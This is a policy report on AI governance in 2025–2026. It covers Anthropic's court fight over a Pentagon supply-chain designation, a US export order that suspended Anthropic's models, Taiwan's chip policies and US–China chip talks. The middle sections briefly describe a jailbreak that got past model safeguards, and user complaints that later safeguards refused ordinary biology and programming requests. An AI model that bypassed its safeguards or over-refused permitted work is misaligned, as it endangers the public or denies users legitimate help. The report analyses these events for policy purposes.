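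In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The 2010 law is about the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a military system. Lin read this to mean covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.

Lin was also unconvinced by the Pentagon's changing account of the danger. Michael first argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation. The Pentagon dropped this argument after Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could attempt something similar, and that nothing in the Pentagon's records explained why its own tests of each new version would miss such tampering. The government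 conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

That left the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic, which the Pentagon attributed in its own memo largely to the company's statements in the press. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. For example, Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

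The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against having courts manage military technology "during an active military conflict", the war with Iran. On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

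The courts could disagree partly because the laws differ. The 2018 act covers manipulation by "any person", while the 2010 law refers to an adversary, so the 2018 act is easier to apply to an American supplier with no hostile aim. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggest that lawmakers had other threats in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what could make them a supply chain risk.

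The two judges in the majority had also stressed how unpredictable AI is. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. But Anthropic concluded that some uses should wait, while the judges concluded that the Pentagon could reject the supplier. Unpredictability better supports Anthropic's conclusion, because replacing Claude with a competitor's model does not remove the problem.

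### The position in late 2026

The rulings left the government's four measures in different positions:

| Measure | Latest ruling |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | Unlawful (district court, August) |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (district court, August) |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Unlawful (district court, August) |
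| Designation under the 2018 law | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, September) |

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it cannot forbid contractors to use Claude for unrelated business. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

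The Pentagon has not waited for the outcome. As of September, it was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer, so the limits no longer restrict what the Pentagon does with AI. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater", though he had an interest in criticizing a competitor. Lin's account of the facts does not show that the Pentagon was planning either of the uses Anthropic had forbidden. If the Pentagon ever does want them, Anthropic's refusal will have delayed it by roughly the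 time it took to change suppliers.

The penalties may matter more for their effect on other companies. Trade groups told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the penalties would discourage debate about "catastrophic misuse". A developer that sees a competitor risk billions of dollars over two contract terms has a strong reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon proposes. Lin's ruling reduces that fear somewhat, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling restores much of it.

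### The order of June 12

Anthropic's second dispute with the government began three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and restricted sensitive requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. Anthropic had warned that without its safeguards Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage", according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

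The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

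The letter was an export control, like the restrictions on AI chips. Export law can apply to people inside the United States because the deemed-export rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export. For example, an American company needs a licence to show controlled designs to an engineer from abroad, even if the designs never leave the building. In the same way, letting an Indian programmer in Seattle use Fable 5 would be a deemed export.

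The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some powerful models (the numbers that make up the trained system), but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. Users of Fable 5 sent it requests over the internet and got answers back but never received its weights, so the order treated the use of a model as an export.

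The exact legal authority is unclear. Anthropic mentions only "national security authorities" in its statement, and Greenberg Traurig does not name a statute. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because the Commerce Department's regulations under that act let officials impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without first publishing a general rule.

### How a nationality rule became a worldwide shutdown

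The government did not order Anthropic to disable the models for Americans, but the company had no quick way to tell which users were American. A website can roughly detect which country a user is in, but it can't distinguish a foreign student in Boston from a US citizen there. ICTbusiness' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* explains that Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality.

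Business customers made this harder because many of them connect Claude to their own software through an API, a channel that lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic sees the request from the customer's program but not the person who caused it. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could breach the order if a foreign employee used an internal tool that automatically passed requests to Fable 5, even if the employee had no account with Anthropic.

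Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone that evening, but its other models stayed available. By its own count, it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

The order also listed no countries. American chip controls treat China differently from Taiwan, but this order applied equally to a Chinese hacker, a Taiwanese chip engineer and a British safety tester. It even covered Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom may have been needed to repair the safeguards.

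### What set off the order

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a method of bypassing a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method led Fable 5 to identify a few minor, already known software flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

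*Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, reports that researchers at Amazon had found the method and used it to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. This sounds more serious than Anthropic's description. The article discloses a tie to Amazon's board, which may be a source of better information as well as a conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, notes another possible trigger, a June 10 post on X in which a well-known figure claimed to have defeated the model's safeguards.

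A different explanation appeared in July. One sentence in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) attributed the shutdown to "a hacking incident linked to China". The article gave no source and no details of the incident.

The evidence for a bypass is much stronger. Anthropic described it on the day of the order, and the government lifted the order after the company strengthened the bypassed safeguards. The order's focus on foreigners is not evidence of a Chinese connection, since export controls always concern foreigners. Officials may also have had secret intelligence about Chinese hackers, but the public record does not establish that they did, which bypass mattered most to them, or how dangerous it was.

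### The return of the models

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company that weeks of negotiation had produced "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on standards for testing the security of AI models. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on July 1, 19 days after switching it off.

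Anthropic had to add safeguards against the weakness the Amazon researchers had found. These blocked more requests related to hacking and sent them to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users soon complained that Fable 5 was refusing basic biology questions and limiting ordinary programming work. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine programming tasks would go to Opus 4.8 and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

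*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes no conditions other than the safeguards and the cooperation on testing. The nationality rule disappeared, which suggests that officials had worried less about foreigners in particular than about what anyone could do with the bypass.

### The case for the order and against it

Officials had good reason to take a bypass seriously. Only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer to the public. A method that exposes a few minor flaws may expose serious ones once more people have experimented with it, and in the first hours nobody could rule that out for this bypass.

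They also had few other options. Ten days before the order, Trump had set up government reviews of advanced models for up to a month before release, but participation was voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). No federal law gave an agency the power to suspend an unsafe model. An export control could take effect within hours, and this one led to stronger safeguards within three weeks.

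Anthropic objected to the evidence and the procedure. Before the release, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic thought every developer's safeguards were vulnerable to narrower methods, and argued that if one such method justified withdrawing a model, no developer could release anything. The company does support giving the government a legal power to block unsafe models, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

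The weakest part of the government's case is that the order didn't match the danger. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, so even if Anthropic had been able to follow the nationality rule precisely, much of the danger would have remained. In practice the order removed all of the danger, but only by also cutting off students, translators and programmers who had nothing to do with hacking. It also took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

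The eventual repair was much narrower, affecting only certain kinds of request. A power to suspend a model's hacking-related functions until Anthropic had fixed them would have dealt with the same concern with far less disruption. The Commerce Department's power was over exports, so it wrote a rule about foreigners, which could work only as a ban on everyone. The bypass led the government to act on June 12, but hundreds of millions of people lost access because of the legal tool it chose.

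It is unclear how much the order improved safety during those 19 days. Attackers lost almost nothing if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things, but the order may have prevented serious harm if the bypass would have led to Mythos-level hacking. The stronger safeguards are a more lasting gain, though Anthropic would probably have added some of them anyway, since it had planned to find and block bypasses while the model was in use.

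The order also changed what other developers could expect. OpenAI gave the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely in July, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the preview as mandatory. A review that was officially voluntary in early June thus seems to have become hard to refuse within weeks. This probably improves safety, because officials can raise concerns before hundreds of millions of people depend on a model.

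Foreign governments learned that the US government could cut their citizens off from the best American models in an evening. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that this gives them a strong incentive to develop their own frontier models or rely on less restrictive partners. That would make the next such US order less effective. It could also add competitors to the race, which makes a disaster more likely in most versions of the race models.

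## Taiwan's own policies and its place in an AI agreement, 2025–2026

Taiwan's factories make the chips for nearly all of the leading frontier models, though Taiwan develops none of these models itself. Its government tries to use that position to protect the island, while sharing enough of the industry to keep American support. Any treaty that limited AI would have to cover Taiwan's factories, yet most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state and would not sign a treaty with it.

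### The silicon shield

Supporters of the silicon shield argue that China would hesitate to attack Taiwan because a war would cut off chips that Chinese industries need. They also argue that the United States and its allies would help defend the island because they need the chips too.

Critics of American export controls point out that the controls have weakened the first claim. But China would still lose access to Taiwan's simpler chips in a war.

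The second claim has a different weakness, which is that fighting would probably shut the factories, so a government that cared only about chips would have little left to fight for once an invasion had begun. American dependence on Taiwan's chips helps Taiwan more before a war, when it gives Washington a reason to prevent one. This dependence also can't be the whole reason for American support, because Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act eight years before Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987.

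Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that AI could make the island less safe. The American lead in AI depends on Taiwanese chips that China cannot buy. If Chinese leaders came to believe this lead was about to become permanent, they could attack both to take the island and to cut off America's chip supply. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain Beijing's main consideration, and they also give reasons for restraint, including China's fragile economy, doubts about its armed forces and the possibility that its leaders think talk of AGI is overblown.

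Existing American data centres would also keep running after an attack on Taiwan, so leaders who expected an American breakthrough within months would gain little from one. Leaders who expect a contest lasting many years have a stronger motive to attack but less reason to hurry.

### Controls on exports and new processes

In June 2025 Taiwan's trade authority added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need a permit to export controlled high-technology goods to them. Seven months earlier, it had become public that a Huawei processor contained a part made by TSMC. American rules already restricted sales of leading-edge chips to both companies, so the listing probably matters more for Taiwanese firms that sell materials or help build chip factories, since American rules may not cover those firms. The listing brought Taiwan closer to Washington, but it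 also reduced China's dependence on Taiwan, which is supposed to deter an attack.

Taiwan also tries to keep its newest manufacturing processes at home. Under what officials call the N-2 rule, TSMC may only use processes abroad that are two generations behind the newest one in Taiwan. Each generation's nominal size is about 0.7 times the previous one's, so 3-nanometre chips are two generations behind 1.4-nanometre chips.

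When the opposition legislator Liu Shu-pin asked for the legal basis of this rule on December 8, 2026, the science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, conceded that it was unwritten, according to 報新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026). Premier Cho Jung-tai called it a shared understanding between the government and the industry. Liu objected that without a law or penalties, companies might move out if Taiwan became unstable. Wu replied that TSMC had promised to stay rooted in Taiwan, that the government had a representative on the company's board, and that the industry would struggle to reproduce its Taiwanese model elsewhere.

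TSMC's record fits a one-generation gap better. In late 2024 its first Arizona factory began making 4-nanometre chips, a refinement of the 5-nanometre generation, when TSMC's newest chips in Taiwan were 3-nanometre. The second Arizona factory is due to make 3-nanometre chips in 2027. Wu said TSMC would begin making 1.4-nanometre chips in Taiwan in the second half of that year, so the rule will hold only if the second Arizona factory does not start production first.

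An unwritten rule is convenient for a government under pressure from Washington, because the government can make exceptions without asking the legislature to change the law. That flexibility also gives the public little assurance that the newest technology will stay in Taiwan.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC has repeatedly enlarged its American plans:

| Date | Total planned US investment |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $12 billion |
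| Before March 2025 | $65 billion |
| March 2025 | $165 billion |
| July 2026 | $265 billion |
| December 2026 | $365 billion (potential) |

The July 2026 plan provides for 12 factories and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The department credited a trade deal that the United States and Taiwan had announced in January. Under that deal, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would guarantee up to the same amount in financing.

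On December 4, Trump attended the groundbreaking for the fifth phase of TSMC's Arizona site (Corrado, Pardo and Spector, 2026, *President Trump speaks at TSMC groundbreaking ceremony in north Phoenix*). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion at the event, according to Stimson (2026) in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) noted that the latest formal statements from TSMC and the US government still listed $265 billion that day.

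These totals are plans, and Taipei has authorised only part of them. Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026) reported in September that the ministry had approved $44 billion since December 2020, which is 17% of the July plan. The power to approve these investments gives the government much more control over TSMC's expansion than the N-2 rule does, provided it is willing to refuse one.

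The new factory could force that choice. Trump said it would be the first to make 1.4-nanometre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC's Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). This conflicts with Wu's timetable unless Trump meant the first in the United States. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in late 2025 and plans to reach 1.4 nanometres in late 2027. If each generation continues to take two years, TSMC would be two generations past 1.4 nanometres in late 2031. The first Arizona factory took three to four years to build, so the new one could be ready around 2030. Making 1.4-nanometre chips there that early would break the N-2 rule.

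Whether the expansion weakens the shield depends on how much production the United States could sustain without Taiwan. Even chips made in Arizona have had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. In 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to achieve any meaningful independence before 2030. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, also expects Arizona's capacity to stay below Taiwan's, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). Kung has an interest in reassuring the public, but the approvals so far support his forecast.

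The expansion will therefore probably have little effect on the shield this decade and a larger effect in the next. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick share the concern that Beijing might act before the new plants are ready.

Refusing to expand would also be risky for Taiwan, because it could bring higher tariffs and lose goodwill in Washington, and the United States would still have reason to find other suppliers. Taiwan has instead bargained over how much to expand. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, proposed that the United States produce domestically half of the chips it needs from Taiwan, and Taiwan's negotiators publicly rejected the idea. After the July 2026 announcement, the cabinet promised to keep TSMC's most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

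### Proposals to disable the factories

Some American strategists have proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invades. Two military scholars, McKinney and Harris, made the best-known proposal in 2021. The threat is meant to make the island less valuable to an invader, and carrying it out would prevent China from capturing the factories.

Yadav and Reason, who studied these proposals for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that threatening to demolish the factories would deter an invasion, because China wants Taiwan mainly for political reasons. Demolition would also destroy the centre of Taiwan's economy. Beijing could then blame "separatists" for the damage, and Washington would have one less reason to send help. If American officials recommended demolition, people in Taiwan might conclude that the United States did not intend to defend them. When an American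 congressman raised the idea in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister said the armed forces would not tolerate it.

The threat to demolish the factories is even less useful if China attacks to slow American AI, since demolishing them would have that effect. The threat could deter only a government that wanted to use the factories itself.

Yadav and Reason find sabotage more credible than demolition, though only as a last resort. Damaging a few delicate parts, such as the photomask plates that carry a chip's pattern, could stop production while leaving the buildings intact. Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, hinted at something similar in 2022 when he said China might seize the golden hen but would get no golden eggs.

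Foreign toolmakers may be able to switch off their machines remotely. That threat is easier to believe than one from Taiwan, because the Dutch or US government would not be destroying its own main industry. A third proposal is to evacuate key engineers. Yadav and Reason think this unlikely to succeed, because someone would have to identify the irreplaceable staff in advance, and those staff would have to agree to leave and, if needed, return.

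### Taiwan in a draft treaty on superintelligence

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would initially govern the system through an Executive Council, each with a veto.

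Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. They would monitor the manufacture of processors and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and server assembly. Much of this work takes place in Taiwan. Any factory without adequate monitoring would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could limit how many chips the world produced each year.

The paper describes this as feasible because the supply chain is so narrow. It estimates that only two or three plants supported the TSMC process then used for most AI chips. Inspectors could also recognise AI chips by their large memory and specialised circuits. But they would need access to the production line, because the outside of a chip reveals little about what it can do. Under a 1987 missile treaty, by contrast, American and Soviet inspectors could learn a lot by weighing and sometimes X-raying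 vehicles as they left a factory.

Monitoring would also have to be nearly perfect. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned amount of training. If one in a thousand of the 64 million H100-equivalents expected in 2027 went missing, those 64,000 could reach it in under five hours, assuming they worked as efficiently as the smaller group.

Scher and colleagues recognise that Taiwan "complicates" their plan. They suggest that it follow the treaty without signing, by declaring itself bound and accepting inspections. Other parts of their text make this harder:

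- Only parties may own or operate factories capable of making AI chips without limit, and sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders face a presumption of denial. Read literally, this would stop Taiwan from running its own factories unless the treaty gave non-signatories that accepted its rules the rights of parties.
- Transfers of AI chipmaking equipment need the consent of the whole council, even between parties. China could therefore block new machines for TSMC.
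- Parties must not impede "reasonable measures" against dangerous AI development in places outside the treaty. Beijing could describe a quarantine of Taiwan as such a measure. Washington would surely disagree, but China would have a legal argument that it lacks today.
- The treaty would restrict research into better chip manufacturing. Taiwan could then no longer stay two generations ahead, and factories abroad would eventually catch up.

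The text is meant as an illustration, and governments would have to negotiate the actual terms, so these are problems to fix. But they show that Taiwan would give up a great deal. It might reasonably ask for security guarantees in return, which China would be very reluctant to accept.

### The nuclear precedent

Scher and colleagues base their solution on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They write that Taiwan adheres to it "without having signed it", but the Republic of China ratified the treaty in 1970, according to a 2014 White House message to Congress. Taiwan ceased to be a party in 1971, after the People's Republic took over China's UN seat, according to NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit. The United States still regards Taiwan as bound by the treaty.

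Nuclear inspections in Taiwan continued after the UN voted in October 1971 to give China's seat to the People's Republic. Under a 1955 agreement, the United States inspected the nuclear material it supplied, and in 1964 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took over that work. The agency's board approved a replacement agreement in February 1971. The agency, the Republic of China and the United States signed it on December 6, six weeks after the UN vote (IAEA, *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement*, 1972). Congress kept it in force through the Taiwan Relations Act, and Taiwan still accepts inspections under it, according to Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission.

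The arrangement at first continued duties that the Republic of China had accepted while it held the UN seat. An AI treaty would have to create new duties for a government that few others recognise, so the 1971 precedent is weaker than the draft implies.

Later events are a better precedent. In 1998 Taiwan accepted stricter inspections through an exchange of letters between its regulator and the IAEA, according to NSC's *IAEA*. By then, China had belonged to the agency for 14 years. In 2014 the United States and Taiwan made a new nuclear agreement through the unofficial offices that serve as their embassies. It bars Taiwan from having plants to enrich uranium or reprocess nuclear fuel. Taiwan can therefore take on new obligations, including a ban on a class of factory, without anyone recognising it as a state.

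The 1971 agreement also restores the American right to inspect an item if the IAEA can no longer inspect it. An AI agreement could include a similar fallback, though China would hardly be satisfied if the United States alone inspected TSMC.

Taiwan's record also includes cheating, since it pursued nuclear weapons programmes that it later abandoned. American pressure led it to close a research reactor in 1988, partly because Taiwan depended on the United States for nuclear fuel and protection. Taiwan still depends on the United States for protection and on foreign suppliers for chipmaking machines, but the United States now also buys its chips and would find it harder to threaten a supplier it could not replace.

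### Other names and other routes

Taiwan belongs to some international bodies under names that leave its status open. It joined APEC, a forum for Pacific trade, in 1991 as "Chinese Taipei". APEC calls its members "economies", and Taiwan sends an envoy to leaders' summits instead of its president. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in January 2002, three weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". Any customs territory that controls its own trade can join the WTO, so members did not have to decide whether Taiwan was a state.

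China accepted Taiwan's entry into both bodies, but it does not always do so. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but Beijing has blocked it since Lai's party took power. NTI notes that Taiwan also cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members of that treaty may not trade certain chemicals with outsiders, so Taiwan's companies lose trade under rules Taiwan had no part in making. The AI draft would treat outsiders similarly, but if Taiwan were left out, members would also cut themselves off from the source of most of their AI chips.

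Beijing would probably object to any wording that treated Taiwan as a state or an equal party. It might claim that its own signature covered the island, which Taipei would reject. But China would also have a strong interest in including Taiwan's chip factories, because otherwise America's main source of AI chips would go unmonitored. China had a similar interest in keeping Taiwan from building nuclear weapons, which may help explain why it has tolerated nuclear inspections there.

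Negotiators could try several routes:

- The new treaty body could sign an agreement with the unofficial American and Taiwanese offices, as in the nuclear case. The two governments already use these offices for chips, since they signed the January 2026 trade deal through them.
- The treaty could admit "chip-producing economies" as well as states. This would give Taiwan a voice, so Beijing would be more likely to resist it.
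- The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could make monitoring a condition of selling machines to TSMC. Nobody would have to recognise Taiwan, but Taipei would have no formal say in the rules.
- Semi-official bodies from Taiwan and China could make a technical agreement, as they did on nuclear safety in 2011. Beijing has refused such dealings with Taiwan's governments since 2016.

An agreement through the unofficial offices seems the most practical, because that channel has worked for decades and lets both sides keep their legal positions. The hardest question would be who inspects. Taiwan has accepted inspectors from an international agency, but it would have good reason to keep Chinese officials out of TSMC because of the risk of espionage. China would be just as unwilling to rely on American reports. Both might accept inspectors from other countries, supported by cameras and seals.

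TSMC's move to Arizona would reduce the legal problem, since nobody disputes American jurisdiction there, but it would also leave Taiwan with less bargaining power when others write the rules.

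## US–China bargaining over AI, chips and Taiwan, 2025–2026

A treaty that would put inspectors in Taiwan's chip factories is a long way off. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed only to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to one American official, to keep people involved in major military decisions. They reached these agreements at three summits that year, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Meanwhile they were bargaining over chips, and a large American arms sale to Taiwan stalled. China had broken off other talks in 2022 and 2024 because of disputes over Taiwan, so it might have made the new AI agreements in return for American concessions on the island.

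### Chips for rare earths, 2025

The second Trump administration began by tightening the chip controls. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay just below the 2023 limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

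The main change between April and July was in trade. China had responded to new American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft and weapons, and American factories were running short. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 sales were part of a deal on magnets. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said American negotiators had used the chip in the trade talks. At the AI talks in Geneva a year earlier, American officials had refused to negotiate over export controls.

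Officials also argued that Chinese developers who kept using Nvidia's chips and software would stay dependent on an American company. That argument is reasonable, especially for the H20, which is poor at training, but like the magnets, it has little to do with the safety of AI models.

Trump and Xi made a similar exchange in South Korea that October. China suspended a much wider set of rare-earth controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. Trump said afterwards that Taiwan had not come up. These deals, which linked technology controls to minerals, are the clearest example of issue linkage in the period.

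### The H200 and China's reluctance to buy it

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the performance measure used in the chip controls, almost seven times the H20's score and more than three times the limit of 4,800 that the Commerce Department set in 2022. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

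The Commerce Department added conditions in January 2026. A US laboratory must test the chips, and Nvidia may send China no more than half as many as it sells to American customers. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government takes its share as an import duty when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing.

The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent. A million of them would increase China's expected stock of AI compute at the end of 2026 by about a quarter, which is more than Epoch AI estimates Huawei will add in the whole year.

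China has bought few of these chips. Bessent told CNBC on November 20, 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" because the Chinese were trying to build their own chip industry. He thought that industry was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chinese officials had been discouraging purchases since 2025. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and in January 2026 Chinese customs officers reportedly held up the first H200s.

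Chinese developers were still complaining of a chip shortage in 2026, so low orders don't show that they have enough chips. More likely, Beijing is willing to accept slower AI progress for a few years in return for a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off.

One proposal is to sell China better chips in return for safety commitments. The United States approved H200 sales to China in return for money and announced no safety commitment with the approval, so it has already given up one of the things it might have offered. China's weak demand also suggests that offering chips would have achieved less than the proposal's supporters hoped.

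### The Nvidia scandal and new limits on chips

In November 2026 chip sales to China became a domestic scandal in the United States. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had suffered, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The board opened an investigation, and Huang resigned abruptly before Trump and Xi met on November 19.

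CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) described a "widening scandal" over advanced American chips reaching China, and a cabinet divided about what to do. The suspicion about one businesswoman and the question of how the chips got there need separate evidence, because an affair does not show that anyone diverted a shipment.

On November 16, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres outside China. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one in another country and use it over the internet to train a model. Rules on shipments to China did not prevent this because the chips stayed abroad.

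Closing that route could have a large effect. Estimates put China's share of AI compute at about 5% without rented chips and an eighth with them. If rented chips explained the whole gap, they would make up more than half of the compute available to Chinese firms. That is an upper bound, since the two estimates also differ in other ways. Enforcement will be hard because data-centre operators in countries such as Malaysia have to know who is behind each customer, much as Anthropic would have had to know its users' nationalities in June.

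Bessent justified the American lead on safety grounds, calling it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers. Officials could have made that argument at any time in 2026, but they acted at the height of the Nvidia scandal. The timing suggests that domestic politics at least hastened the decision, though the department may have been drafting the limits for months.

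China did not cancel the summit in retaliation. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). This is further evidence that China will talk about AI while the United States is tightening chip controls, as China did in 2023.

### China's own technology controls

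On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

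Unlike the American order that shut down Fable 5, the draft does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, app or API.

The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. The draft could improve safety if officials used licensing to examine models before companies published the weights, which can't be recalled once downloaded. Officials could also use licensing to keep valuable technology in China or as leverage in negotiations with Washington. The simplified licensing for open-source exports suggests that Beijing wants to keep the foreign users that free models attract.

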